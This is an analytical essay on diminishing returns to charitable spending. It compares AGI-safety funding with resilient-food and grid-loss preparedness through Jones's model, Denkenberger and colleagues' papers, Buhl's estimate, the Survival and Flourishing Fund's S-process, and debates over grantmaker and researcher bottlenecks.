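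The model compares this reduction with the consumption people give up. It assumes that an American life is worth $10 million, about 180 times yearly consumption per person, and that future generations have no value. In the baseline, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. If ξ is 0.2 instead of 0.5, the best share falls to 7.2 percent.

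Jones then ran the model 10 million times, drawing each uncertain parameter uniformly from a range. The risk varied from 0 to 2 percent, φ from 0 to 1, ξ from 0 to 0.99, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and T from 5 to 20 years. The best share averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of runs and zero in 33.1 percent. When Jones also counted one future generation as large as today's population, the best share was at least 1 percent in 84.2 percent of runs. The percentages of runs depend on the ranges Jones chose, so 65.1 percent isn't the probability that spending at least 1 percent of GDP is justified.

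Part of the argument holds for any smooth curve. If s is the best share of GDP to spend, then s/(1 − s) equals the elasticity of risk with respect to spending, times the remaining risk, times the value of life relative to yearly consumption. Jones suggests cautious values of 0.01 for the elasticity, 1 percent for the remaining risk and 180 for the relative value of life, which give a best share of 1.8 percent. A constant elasticity of 0.01 would mean an η of 1.01, so this rough calculation fits a nearly logarithmic curve. Each doubling of spending would lower a 1 percent risk by about 69 microprobabilities.

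The simulation results depend on the exponential curve. Its slope at zero spending is finite, so even the first dollar spent can bring less than a dollar of benefit. In the model this happens roughly when ξ × T × W is below 1, where W is what people would pay to remove all the removable risk, as a multiple of yearly GDP. In the baseline, W is 0.6 and the product is 3. With a power-law or logarithmic curve whose slope is infinite at zero, the best amount would never be zero, so the 33.1 percent of runs with no spending would all have some. The average of 8.1 percent and the share of runs above 1 percent would also change.

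The choice of function matters far more at the scale of philanthropy. Suppose spending removes a share of the removable risk equal to 0.5 × X^0.3, where X is total spending divided by annual American GDP (about $30 trillion). Spending one year's GDP then removes half of that risk, as in Jones's baseline. At $300 million, however, the next dollar removes nearly 700 times as much risk on this curve as on the exponential. In slides from August 2025, Jones concluded that spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, or $100 billion, is straightforward to justify. An assumption about the effect of a whole year's GDP can inform a decision of that size, but it barely constrains the slope at a few hundred million dollars.

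### Exponents in a model of AGI safety spending

Cook and Corlouer built their curve for philanthropic budgets, and split spending between research and influence over how developers build AGI. The stock of research R grows each year by x^0.3 R^α, less whatever becomes obsolete, where x is the year's spending on research. Influence follows the same form with an exponent of 0.2. Doubling a year's spending multiplies that year's additions by 1.23 for research and 1.15 for influence. Cook and Corlouer use η for the exponent on spending. If η instead means steepness, which is one minus that exponent, it is 0.7 for research and 0.8 for influence, with 90 percent intervals of 0.4 to 0.9 and 0.5 to 0.9.

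The exponent α corresponds to −β in the growth formula. It is negative if progress comes to depend on a few problems that only a few people can solve, and positive if earlier work breaks problems into pieces that more people can tackle. Cook's best guess is zero, with a 90 percent interval from −1.5 to 1, so the model doesn't settle whether research becomes cheaper or more expensive as it accumulates.

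Cook supplied all these values after thinking about each for at least five minutes, and sometimes no longer. The 0.3 is close to the 0.33 that Mairesse and colleagues found for investigators' papers, but this is weak support because 0.3 describes a whole community's research, while 0.33 describes publications per person. Cook and Corlouer suggest estimating the exponent from citations, researchers' output or votes on posts on the Alignment Forum, an online venue for alignment research. None of these would measure how research output affects risk.

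The S-shaped success curve in their model can cancel the diminishing returns to research. Leaving influence aside, the value of one more unit of research is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the chance that AGI goes well. As P rises from 10 to 50 percent, this product grows from 0.09 to 0.25, or 2.8-fold. Yearly spending could grow more than fourfold over the same period before the next dollar was worth less than at the start. An accurate estimate of the research exponent is therefore not enough to determine how quickly the value of money falls.

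### Curves drawn by evaluators

Grantmakers can also ask evaluators to estimate the curve directly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does this through its S-process. The fund had organised about $152 million in gifts and grants by the end of 2025, according to Longterm Wiki. Its *SFF-2021-H2 S-process recommendations announcement* explains that evaluators, called recommenders, specify a marginal value function for each applicant and adjust it after discussing the applicant together. Funders draw separate curves for how much money they want each recommender to direct. The S stands for simulation, because everyone can see how different curves would divide the money before anyone commits to a grant.

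In the 2021 round, a recommender set three numbers for each applicant: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the curvature of the line between them. Software then applied the equal-margins rule to individual organisations, allocating money $1,000 at a time to whichever applicant had the highest remaining marginal value in that recommender's judgement.

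If one recommender uses the same scale for an alignment group and a group working on resilient foods, a grantmaker can compare the value of the next dollar to each directly from their curves, without a general law. Comparing two recommenders' curves for the same applicant can also show whether they disagree about its quality or about how much money it can use. A grantmaker who has read a group's budget may know that the next $200,000 would pay for two researchers and that the following $200,000 would go unspent, which can't be learned from an elasticity for Canadian chemistry.

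But the answers depend on how the recommender draws the line. Suppose two applicants have equally valuable first dollars, and both lines fall straight to zero, one at $200,000 and the other at $1 million. A $600,000 budget then splits into $100,000 and $500,000. The second applicant gets five times as much only because its endpoint is five times as high. Recommenders may set higher endpoints for applicants who ask for more, so part of the measured curve may reflect the size of the request. The curves are also forecasts, and agreement between recommenders doesn't show that a grant lowered any risk.

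A funder could build a curve for a whole field by adding up how much money all the applicants can use at each marginal value. For example, three applicants might have first dollars worth 10, 5 and 2.5 units, with each applicant's marginal value falling in a straight line to zero at $1 million. The field could then use $500,000 before marginal value falls to 5, $1.25 million before it falls to 2.5, and $2.3 million before it falls to 1. The implied η is about 0.76 between $500,000 and $1.25 million, and 1.5 between $1.25 million and $2.3 million. Returns seem to fall increasingly fast because there are only three applicants. If more money drew in new organisations as good as the first, the real curve would be much flatter, but recommenders can only draw curves for groups that apply.

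## The models that favour resilience because little has been spent on it

Most of the published case for spending the next dollar on resilience instead of AGI safety comes from two papers by the same four researchers, one from 2021 on preparing for the loss of electricity and industry and one from 2022 on resilient foods. For the 2022 paper, Denkenberger and colleagues built two versions of a model. The next dollar does 400 times as much good in resilient foods as in AGI safety in one version, and 100 times as much in the other. Both figures depend on returns being logarithmic and on less than $1 million having been spent on resilient foods.

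Three of the four authors have ties to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a nonprofit that researches resilient foods and could gain from more funding for them. Two of the four have also published on AGI safety.

The model draws each uncertain input at random from a range, calculates the good done per dollar, and repeats this 32,000 times. Denkenberger chose the inputs for one version and Sandberg for the other. Denkenberger took several of his from a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes. Both versions use the same AGI safety submodel.

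### The value of one more AGI safety researcher

The AGI safety submodel comes from the Oxford Prioritisation Project's model of the cost-effectiveness of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. It also uses work by Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey, then at the Future of Humanity Institute. Nobody had formally published the model, but Denkenberger and colleagues considered it the only credible public model of its kind. They increased several of its inputs, including the size of the risk and the cost of a researcher.

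The submodel first estimates the risk that will remain after all expected safety work. One method multiplies a 16 percent chance of existential catastrophe over the next 100 years by the 26 percent share of that risk that comes from AGI, which gives about 4 percent. The other method estimates the AGI risk directly, at 8 percent. With two-thirds of the weight on the first method, the average is about 5.4 percent.

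The submodel next estimates the value of one more researcher. It projects that about 500 people will be working on AGI safety by the time risky systems arrive, and assumes that doubling the total work would avert a further 3 percent of the bad scenarios. Each of the 500 added researchers would then avert 0.006 percent on average. Under logarithmic returns, the first of them would be worth about 1.4 times the average. If the benefit is a ln S, where S is the number of researchers, doubling the field from 500 to 1,000 adds a ln 2, or (a ln 2)/500 per person. The first added researcher contributes about a/500, which is 1/ln 2 times as much.

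A researcher who joins now may also attract others, so the submodel multiplies the result by 2.3. One new researcher averts about 0.019 percent of a 5.4 percent risk, or roughly 10 microprobabilities. A career costs $6 million, so the cost per microprobability is about $575,000 when calculated from mean inputs.

Denkenberger and colleagues describe the result as the value of AGI safety "at the $3 billion margin". They considered this field size cautious because donors had already pledged more than $1 billion. It also matches the submodel's inputs of 500 careers at $6 million each. The submodel's range of 90 to 1,000 researchers corresponds to a field of about $540 million to $6 billion. Doubling the field halves the value of the next researcher if the other inputs stay the same, so the result depends heavily on whether $3 billion is still the right size.

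Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that the multiplier of 2.3 favours AGI safety, because the submodel counts the extra recruits' work but not their pay. Paying all 2.3 researchers would cost $13.8 million instead of $6 million, which would cancel the multiplier.

The shape of the curve hardly affects this side of the comparison, because the input describes a doubling of the field and no reasonable curve bends very much over a single doubling. With a square-root curve instead of a logarithm, the first added researcher would be worth 1.2 times the average rather than 1.4. Even if η were 2, that researcher would be worth only twice the average.

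### What the food programme would buy

The food input covers a programme of planning, research and development that would make the field many times larger. The survey asked what around $100 million would achieve. The table gives the mean inputs for both versions, with losses measured as a share of humanity's long-term potential.

| Mean input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the programme | $80 million | $40 million |
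| Years for which it stays useful | 20 | about 75 |
| Yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Long-term potential lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss the programme prevents | 30% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of a sudden 10% fall in food production | 3% | 0.9% |
| Long-term potential lost in such a fall | 13% | 0.03% |
| Share of that loss the programme prevents | 30% | 30% |

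Some of these choices count against resilient foods. The survey version includes only a war that the United States or Russia starts by mistake, and leaves out deliberate attacks and any war involving China. The AGI submodel also covers a century of risk, while the food programme stops being useful after a few decades.

Denkenberger and colleagues calculate that having the programme in place a year earlier would preserve 0.2 percent of humanity's long-term potential in the survey version and 0.008 percent in Sandberg's. Over its useful life, the programme would preserve about 4 percent and 0.6 percent, respectively. The average cost of preserving a millionth of that potential is about $2,000 in the survey version and $6,700 in Sandberg's.

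Even on average, preparation looks far cheaper than AGI safety at $575,000, and this comparison doesn't yet include logarithmic returns on the food side. Most of the advantage comes from assumptions about tractability. In the survey version, $1 million of preparation removes nearly 0.4 percent of the expected loss from food catastrophes, while $1 million of AGI safety removes about 0.003 percent of the AGI risk. Food catastrophes are also the bigger problem in the survey version, with an expected loss of 13 percent of humanity's potential over 20 years, compared with 5.4 percent for AGI over a century, although Denkenberger and colleagues call AGI the more important of the two. In Sandberg's version, the expected loss from food catastrophes is only 2.6 percent over 75 years.

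### From the average dollar to the next one

The results compare resilient foods with AGI safety at three levels of spending. Confidence means the share of simulated outcomes in which the money does more good if spent on resilient foods than on AGI safety.

| Dollar spent on resilient foods | Survey version: ratio to AGI safety | Confidence | Sandberg's version: ratio to AGI safety | Confidence |
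|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next dollar now | 400 | 98% | 100 | 99% |
| Average over the programme | 20 | 92% | 10 | 97% |
| 100 millionth dollar | 6 | 84% | 4 | 93% |

Only the average comes from the survey and the other inputs. The logarithm supplies the other two rows. If s is the money already spent, T is the total once the programme is complete, and r = T/s, then

value of the next dollar ÷ value of the average dollar = (r − 1)/ln r

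value of the average dollar ÷ value of the last dollar = r ln r/(r − 1)

Growth from $1 million to $100 million makes the next dollar worth about 21 times the average, as in the earlier example, and growth to $40 million makes it worth about 11 times. This matches the table, where the ratio rises from 20 to 400 in the survey version and from 10 to 100 in Sandberg's. But in the preprint's text, Denkenberger and colleagues put the next dollar at only 5 and 3 times the average. Those factors would be right if the field had already spent about $7 million and $6 million respectively, rather than $1 million.

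The bottom row doesn't show which factors are correct. The ratios for the last dollar would be about 4 and 3 if the field had spent $1 million, and about 7 and 4.5 if it had spent $6 million to $7 million. The preprint may combine results from runs with different field sizes. The abstract of Denkenberger and colleagues' accepted manuscript gives the same confidence levels as the table, while the preprint's abstract gives slightly higher ones. The table fits the formula and the stated spending of under $1 million. If the factors of 5 and 3 are correct, the next dollar's advantage falls from 400 to 100 in the survey version and from 100 to 30 in Sandberg's.

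In the table, the assumption of logarithmic returns multiplies the advantage of resilient foods by 20 in the survey version and by 10 in Sandberg's, as much as all the other assumptions combined. If returns didn't diminish, every dollar would be worth the average, and the ratios would stay at 20 and 10. Assuming logarithmic returns therefore raises the estimated advantage of resilient foods at the start of the programme and lowers it at the end. A funder who rejects that assumption still has a reason to prefer resilient foods, as long as the estimate of the average is sound.

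The logarithm also makes the next dollar's ratio, the paper's most striking number, less sensitive to the programme's total cost than to the amount already spent. Suppose the same benefits required total spending of $1 billion instead of $100 million. In the survey version, the average ratio would fall from 20 to 2 and the last dollar's ratio from 6 to about 0.4, but the next dollar's ratio would only fall from 400 to about 270. If the total stayed at $100 million but $5 million had already been spent instead of $1 million, the next dollar's ratio would fall to about 120. Denkenberger and colleagues estimated past spending mostly from volunteers' time.

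The inputs don't reproduce the average ratios either. A cost of $575,000 per microprobability for AGI safety, against $2,000 and $6,700 for preparation, implies ratios of nearly 300 and about 90, not 20 and 10. Denkenberger and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possible cause is that the submodel draws the number of AGI safety researchers from a normal distribution that includes values close to zero. Dividing by such a small number makes each researcher look extremely productive, so a few of these draws could raise the AGI safety mean many times over. Denkenberger and colleagues warn that ratios of means are sensitive to this kind of variation, and they trust the confidence levels more.

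### Eight replies and one expert

The survey went to 32 researchers, and eight replied. Two of the eight had co-written the paper, and four had ties to ALLFED, which ran the survey. Denkenberger and colleagues say ALLFED's members would probably overestimate both the long-term harm of nuclear war and the benefit of resilient foods, and underestimate the uncertainty. They add that the wording may have pushed answers the same way, because asking for "percent mitigation" implies there would be some.

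Each run of the model draws one of the eight answers at random. Every respondent therefore determines an eighth of the runs, so anyone with an extreme view has great influence. Answers for the harm from a 10 percent fall in food production range from 0.03 to 40 percent of humanity's potential. A single answer of 40 percent would contribute 5 percentage points of the 13 percent mean.

Sandberg's estimate of the harm from these smaller food shocks is over 400 times lower than the survey's mean. The shocks account for about 60 percent of the programme's benefit in the survey version but hardly matter in Sandberg's. Removing them from the survey version would lower its average ratio from 20 to about 8 and its ratio for the next dollar from 400 to about 160, so the ranking doesn't depend on them.

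To test the ranking, Denkenberger and colleagues moved inputs to the pessimistic ends of their ranges until the next dollar was better spent on AGI safety. They had to change three inputs in the survey version and five in Sandberg's. In the survey version, they had to lower the yearly chance of nuclear war to about 0.005 percent, lower the share of harm prevented to 3 percent, and assume much less harm from smaller food shocks.

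But they varied only the inputs for resilient foods, because the Oxford Prioritisation Project had already considered the uncertainty in the AGI safety inputs. They also didn't try another returns curve. The result for the 100 millionth dollar reverses if AGI risk is 20 percent instead of 5.4 percent and doubling AGI safety work would avert 10 percent of that risk instead of 3 percent. Both values are at the top of the submodel's ranges. With them, AGI safety becomes about 12 times as cost-effective, and the ratio for the 100 millionth dollar falls from 6 to 0.5 in the survey version and from 4 to 0.3 in Sandberg's. The next dollar still does 32 and 8 times as much good in resilient foods as in AGI safety. Someone more worried about AI than the researchers are could therefore agree that resilient foods should get the next dollar, but not that they should get $100 million.

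### The Unjournal evaluations

The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public reviews of research, asked three evaluators to assess the paper. They gave it overall scores of 40, 80 and 65 out of 100 (Taylor 2023, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*). The anonymous evaluator who gave the 40 considered the topic extremely important but had little confidence in the numbers. Anca Hanea, a specialist in risk analysis, gave the 80 but noted that nobody had tested the structure of the model. The political scientist Scott Janzwood, a former colleague of Sandberg, gave the 65 and said he wasn't qualified to judge the methods.

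The anonymous evaluator was surprised that the paper tested no alternative to the logarithm, since its whole premise depends on that curve. The evaluator also doubted that any smooth curve was appropriate. On the evaluator's reading, about $86 million pays for the invention of a resilient food, which feeds nobody until the invention is finished. The marginal value of money would then be zero until the 86 millionth dollar, which would deliver the entire benefit. Denkenberger and colleagues replied that the money covers research, planning and pilot projects, and that some early research costs little but raises the chance of success.

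Their reply is convincing for research and planning, where a funder can pay for one study at a time. It is less convincing for pilot plants, which typically cost $1 million to $20 million each for new chemical processes. If the programme really is all or nothing, a funder should look at its average value, and resilient foods still lead by 20 and 10 times. But the funder would have to commit the whole amount, and couldn't count on a small donation doing 400 times as much good as one to AGI safety.

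The evaluator made a more serious criticism of the average itself, calling it "prima facie absurd" that $86 million could prevent so much of the harm from a full-scale nuclear war. The estimate seemed to leave out the cost of spreading the knowledge and supplying raw materials, and to assume that distribution networks would survive. Denkenberger and colleagues answered that they had counted only preparation before a disaster, and that preparation would make feeding people afterwards cheaper than relying on stored food. They did agree that their estimate was probably too low, and said they had since raised it, but they gave no new figure.

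The paper's own comparisons support the evaluator's doubts. Denkenberger and colleagues justify the budget by pointing to one of the 15 centres in CGIAR, an international network for agricultural research. Such a centre costs about $20 million to $50 million a year, so $80 million would run one for roughly two to four years. If the true cost were ten times as high for the same benefit, the average ratio would be about 2 in the survey version and 1 in Sandberg's. If returns were also all-or-nothing, most of the case for preferring resilient foods would disappear.

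The evaluator also objected to using AGI safety as the yardstick, because a mediocre programme can look excellent beside a poor one. Denkenberger and colleagues replied that they would have used Open Philanthropy's estimate for its last dollar, had it been available. That estimate was $200 trillion per world saved, or $200 million per microprobability, and they put their own programme at about 10,000 times as cost-effective. AGI safety, at $575,000 per microprobability, is also about 350 times as cost-effective as Open Philanthropy's last dollar. These two estimates of marginal cost-effectiveness are so far apart that beating either one is weak evidence of a programme's absolute value.

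Sandberg's version was criticized for surveying only one person, who was also an author. Denkenberger and colleagues said that Sandberg hadn't seen the inputs for the survey version, but conceded that the field is small and that its members may all anchor on the same early estimates. They also said they meant the comparison to attract more funding to resilient foods, not to move money out of AGI safety. They chose AGI because many people consider it the greatest risk.

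### Preparing for the loss of industry

The 2021 paper applies the same method to events that could cut off electricity worldwide, such as an extreme solar storm, a coordinated cyber attack or nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere. Protecting the American grid against solar storms and such explosions would cost about $20 billion, so Denkenberger and colleagues studied cheaper preparations, such as a backup radio network, plans for farming without industrial fertiliser, and ways to convert ships to wind power. They estimated that only thousands of people knew about these measures.

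One version of the model uses Denkenberger's inputs and a poll at a 2018 effective altruism conference, and the other uses Sandberg's inputs. Both give about 99 percent confidence that the next dollar does more good in resilience than in AGI safety. For the 30 millionth dollar, confidence falls to 88 percent in the version with the poll and to 50 percent in the version with Sandberg's inputs.

After $30 million has been spent on preparation, Sandberg's inputs give a confidence of 50 percent, which is no reason to prefer either field. The 99 percent confidence for the next dollar therefore comes almost entirely from how little anyone has spent so far. But in the resilient-foods paper, Sandberg's version still gives 93 percent at the end of the programme, so neglect isn't the only reason resilient foods are favoured.

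In a summary written before publication, Denkenberger and colleagues say they had to move four inputs to their pessimistic ends in Sandberg's version, and seven in the other, to make AGI safety the better use of the next dollar. But the paper isn't independent support for the resilient-foods result, because it has the same authors, assumes logarithmic returns, and uses a slightly modified form of the same AGI safety submodel with the same $3 billion margin.

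### An outside estimate of food pilots

In Rethink Priorities' 2022 *Speedrun*, Marie Buhl estimated the value of pilot projects that would show how quickly people could expand food production in a nuclear winter. Buhl spent about 10 hours on the first draft and another 5 to 10 after comments from ALLFED, and warned that the result was extremely rough. The pilots would cost $10 million to $100 million and lower existential risk by 0.01 percentage points for every $260 million spent, or $2.6 million per microprobability. The 70 percent interval runs from $22,000 to $27 million per microprobability. The results varied so much between runs of the model that Buhl took the median of 11 runs.

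Buhl put existential risk from nuclear war this century at about 0.18 percent. Buhl estimated that the pilots would have a 15 to 60 percent chance of getting governments or philanthropists to adopt strong food plans, and that those plans would remove 5 to 30 percent of the risk from nuclear winter. Buhl called both ranges intuition.

ALLFED's estimates are about 100 times as optimistic as Buhl's, mostly because Buhl expects a nuclear war to do much less lasting damage. Their estimates of the chance of war are similar. Buhl used 5 to 26 percent for the century, and the survey version's 0.6 percent a year comes to about 12 percent over 20 years. But Buhl's figures imply that a full-scale war would destroy only about 1 percent of humanity's long-term potential in expectation, compared with 7 percent for Sandberg and 42 percent for the survey. Differences over how well preparation would work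 explain less of the gap. Buhl's two ranges together imply that the pilots would prevent about 7 percent of the harm, compared with 20 percent for Sandberg and 30 percent for the survey.

Some of this gap arises because Buhl's model covers only the path from nuclear winter to existential catastrophe, while the survey asked about any loss of potential. A commenter on the post suggests that people who expect greater long-term harm may be thinking of a war that leaves survivors with worse values, which a later AGI could then make permanent. People who give that possibility little weight should have estimates closer to Buhl's.

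*Increase in future potential due to mitigating food shocks* describes the figures for long-term harm in both Buhl's post and the 2022 paper as direct guesses, and tries to improve on them with an explicit model. It cautions that its own results aren't very resilient. Another comment on Buhl's post estimates that preventing such food shocks worldwide from 2024 to 2100 would raise humanity's future potential by 0.378 percent, with a range from −0.737 to 2.01 percent. Over the same period, the total loss from nuclear war would be about 2.7 percent with Sandberg's inputs and 19 percent with the survey's. The newer estimate is much lower than either, and its range includes negative values.

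### The Impact List exchange

The question of whether low funding should raise an estimate of marginal value came up again in July 2026, in the comments on *Introducing Impact List*. Impact List is a website that ranks philanthropists by the estimated good their donations do. Its creator had two AI models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable, write an assessment of ALLFED with little prompting. The models later extended it to ALLFED's effect on existential risk, starting from Buhl's estimate. They estimated that a marginal donation to a resilient-food organisation would do a third as much good per dollar as Buhl's pilots, partly because Buhl had modelled a hypothetical large project rather than a current donation. This raises the cost to about $7.8 million per microprobability.

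Denkenberger objected that ALLFED had received so little money that its marginal value should be higher than Buhl's estimate, not three times lower. He also expected a similar impact from the cheaper pilots ALLFED was now planning, such as growing plants under simulated nuclear-winter conditions.

Whether AI safety or resilient food looks more cost-effective can depend on which way a funder adjusts Buhl's figure for resilient food. Impact List puts AI safety at $1.2 million per microprobability. If Buhl's figure is adjusted up to $7.8 million, resilient food costs more than six times as much as AI safety. If the next dollar is instead worth 20 times the average, as in the survey version, Buhl's figure falls to $130,000 and resilient food costs about a ninth as much as AI safety. Nobody in the exchange offered evidence about ALLFED's next grant that would settle which adjustment is right.

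Denkenberger has the better argument about the direction of a returns curve. Buhl estimated the average value of a series of pilots, and if a funder can start with the best one, the first dollars should do more good than that average. But the AI models also addressed what a donation would buy. If it pays for general research that never leads to a pilot, it could do less good than the average pilot, however little ALLFED has received. Low funding raises marginal value only when good, affordable projects lack money, and some cheap first steps in resilience may well be such projects.

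Denkenberger also noticed that the AI models marked down whichever part of ALLFED's work lacked its own estimate. When estimating benefits within this century, they had an evaluation of policy work and marked down the pilots, but when estimating benefits for existential risk, they had an evaluation of the pilots and marked down the rest. Denkenberger thought it more defensible to assume that all of ALLFED's work was about equally cost-effective, because ALLFED tries to equalise marginal returns across its projects.

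Impact List also doesn't currently distinguish average from marginal effectiveness, although its creator says in the launch post, *Introducing Impact List*, that the software could. Its figure of $1.2 million for AI safety may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of either the average dollar or the next one.

Denkenberger compared that figure with the papers' median of $2.5 million for the 3 billionth dollar of AGI safety spending, and called the agreement pretty good. The median is higher than the $575,000 implied by the mean inputs because a few very favourable runs raise the mean. The median is also close to Buhl's $2.6 million for food pilots. On these two estimates, resilient foods have no advantage on average, and the case for giving them the next dollar depends entirely on how steeply returns fall.

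Another criticism from the AI models was that the papers' figures for the next dollar were out of date because the field had spent more since. ALLFED had received nearly $1.3 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund alone by June 2022, according to *ALLFED*, an entry on an effective altruism website. Denkenberger agreed with the criticism but replied that the papers also covered much larger budgets, and that resilience had still come out ahead. But that result relies on the survey's and Sandberg's estimates of long-term harm, the inputs Buhl disputes most.

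Denkenberger expected spending on AGI safety to go well beyond $3 billion, which would lower the value of each additional dollar. Nuclear and pandemic risks had risen since 2021, but AGI might arrive sooner, leaving fewer years for resilience to help. Overall, Denkenberger judged that the comparison between hundreds of millions of dollars for resilience and the expected spending on AGI safety hadn't changed much.

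## The view that people, not money, set the limit in alignment research

Denkenberger expects each dollar for AGI safety to do less good as spending passes $3 billion. Some grantmakers in the field think the main limit is a shortage of people, not money. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving, writing as lukeprog, argues that most of the available money is unspent because too few people can find and vet good projects. On this view, returns stay nearly constant as long as money can employ or equip capable people, and drop sharply once it can't.

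Suppose 200 people could do useful alignment research this year, and each costs $400,000. Each $400,000 then pays for another researcher until spending reaches $80 million, so the last dollar does as much good as the first. Another $20 million would do almost nothing that year because nobody suitable would be left to hire. If value instead grew with the logarithm of yearly spending, marginal value at $80 million would be a quarter of what it was at $20 million, and at $100 million it would still be a fifth. If the capacity view is right, the logarithm understates the value of extra money below the limit and overstates it above.

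The limit rises as people join the field. If the number of suitable people grows by 40 percent, the field can use $112 million the next year with no loss of value. A large budget is therefore not in itself a reason to send the next dollar elsewhere. A funder choosing between alignment research and resilience would need to know how close each field is to its limit, and couldn't learn that from past spending.

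### Researchers, managers, grantmakers and time

Researchers may be scarce, but so may the founders and managers who run their organisations, or the grantmakers who decide what to fund. A simple formula shows how these shortages interact:

researchers at work = the smallest of M/c, R, P and G

Here M is the money available, c is the yearly cost of one researcher, and R is the number of suitable researchers. P is the number of places that founders and managers can supervise well, and G is the number of researchers whose funding grantmakers have time to assess. Suppose there is money for 2,000 researchers, but only 1,500 suitable people, 1,200 well-supervised places, and enough grantmaker time to assess funding for 1,000. The field then employs 1,000 researchers, and more money doesn't raise that number. Doubling grantmaker time adds only 200 researchers, because there are only 1,200 places.

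Stephen McAleese counted about 400 full-time workers in AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in September 2025. Technical research, which includes alignment, doubled from 300 people to 600, growing about 26 percent a year. The rest of the field, mostly policy and governance, grew from 100 to 500. Marcus Abramovitch, commenting on Muehlhauser's post, extrapolated the total to about 1,400 by May 2026. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that this was probably too low, because McAleese's count missed some company staff and academics. In 2025, technical workers alone outnumbered the 500 people whom Denkenberger and colleagues projected would work on AGI safety by the time risky systems arrive.

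Money can raise the number of researchers, but with a delay. MATS, a training programme for the field, began with five fellows and now takes around 100 people at a time, several times a year. It admits 4 to 7 percent of applicants and reports that more than 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. The low admission rate could mean that many capable people lack a place, or that most applicants aren't suitable. More training money would quickly produce more good researchers only in the first case. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a grantmaker who joined Coefficient Giving in 2021 describes moving full-time to grants that bring people into the field. The grantmaker judged the team making those grants to be several times as impactful as the technical team, perhaps ten times.

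Founders and managers are harder to train in groups. Muehlhauser says dozens of projects still need founders, including a credible scorecard of AI companies and better technology for verifying agreements about AI. Coefficient Giving has hired grantmakers straight from university who soon directed large sums, but it can hire only so many before it needs experienced managers for them. The same shortage could limit a research group that has money for twenty junior researchers but only one person able to supervise them.

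Abramovitch reads another estimate as implying that there are perhaps 50 full-time AI safety grantmakers in the world. According to Muehlhauser, a new one at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. Grantmakers spend some of their time on unsolicited proposals and renewals. They spend much more time per dollar on what they call active grantmaking, which means identifying a gap, designing a project to fill it and persuading a founder to take it on.

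Adding any of these people takes time. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of those programmes argues that money received today is worth more than money received in two years, because organisations need time to hire and make plans. Suppose a group of 20 researchers can double in size each year once it has the money, and the deadline is four years away. If the money comes now, the group has 20, 40, 80 and then 160 researchers, which adds up to 300 researcher-years of work. If the money comes two years later, it has 20, 20, 20 and then 40, which adds up to 100. A bigger grant in the third year can't make up the difference, because the group still can't grow any faster.

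### A team that tripled

The best natural test of the capacity view comes from Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team, which made $40 million in grants in 2024 and was on track for more than $140 million in 2025. Jake Mendel, a member of the team, reports in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025) that its headcount and grants both roughly tripled in a year. The team thinks the distribution of impact per dollar stayed about the same, meaning that it made more of its best grants as well as more ordinary ones.

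If returns were logarithmic in the team's yearly spending, marginal value would have fallen to 29 percent of its 2024 level. The added $100 million would have done about half as much good per dollar, on average, as the last dollar of 2024. A team that could measure impact at all well would probably notice a difference that large. Mendel's report fits a much flatter curve. Even if the team had missed a one-third fall in marginal value, η would be only about 0.32.

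With logarithmic returns, however, marginal value falls 3.5-fold only if the team's grants are the whole field. If everyone else spent $100 million in each year, the field grew from $140 million to $240 million, and marginal value would have fallen by only about 42 percent. If returns depend on cumulative spending and the field had spent $500 million before 2025, another $140 million would lower marginal value by 22 percent. A team judging its own grants could easily miss a change of that size.

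The test also changed both money and staff at once. Suppose the good done is proportional to the square root of money times staff. With three times the staff and 3.5 times the money, impact per dollar falls by 7 percent, which is small enough to look "about the same". If the money had grown 3.5-fold and the staff not at all, impact per dollar would have fallen by nearly half. So Mendel's result is good evidence that money and grantmakers together had nearly constant returns, but it doesn't measure the effect of another dollar when the number of grantmakers is fixed, which is the situation a donor faces when giving money without adding staff.

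Each new grantmaker may open a new area for funding, with its own diminishing returns, rather than add money to an area the team already funds. A colleague who commented on Mendel's post said that without Mendel the team would have made fewer and weaker grants in theory and in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. The colleague suspects that other areas of similar size still lack someone who understands them. Suppose returns in each area are logarithmic and one grantmaker spends $40 million in one area. If the team grows to three grantmakers who divide $140 million equally among three such areas, each area gets about $47 million and marginal value falls by 14 percent. If all $140 million went to the first area, marginal value would fall by 71 percent. Returns within each area could therefore diminish as quickly as Cotton-Barratt argued while the team's marginal returns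 barely fall, until the team runs out of neglected areas.

Mendel gives an example of how a grantmaker can find new uses for money. The researcher Jason Gross asked for $10,000 for computing power. Mendel encouraged bigger plans, and their conversations led to a $1 million grant to Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who went on to found Theorem, a company that works on mathematically proving that software behaves as intended. They say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant. A funder who looked only at the original request would have concluded that the project could use $10,000. Theorem later raised money at a high valuation, which is evidence of investor demand but doesn't measure how much the extra $990,000 lowered the risk from AI.

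The team was also judging its own grants, in a post meant to attract applicants. One commenter, who had criticised the funder before, thinks most of its grantmakers lack detailed models of the hardest parts of alignment. If so, their impression that 2025's grants were as good as 2024's is weak evidence of whether either year's grants reduced the risk.

Opportunities could have improved at the same time. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, written by a grantmaker, says that technical safety offers significantly better opportunities than it did in 2021. If the coefficient a doubled over the period of the test, marginal value would fall only to 57 percent of its starting level under the logarithm, even though diminishing returns were just as steep. Shorter timelines could have a similar effect. Someone who comes to expect powerful AI sooner may value a project more because it will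 finish in time, even if it is weaker than last year's.

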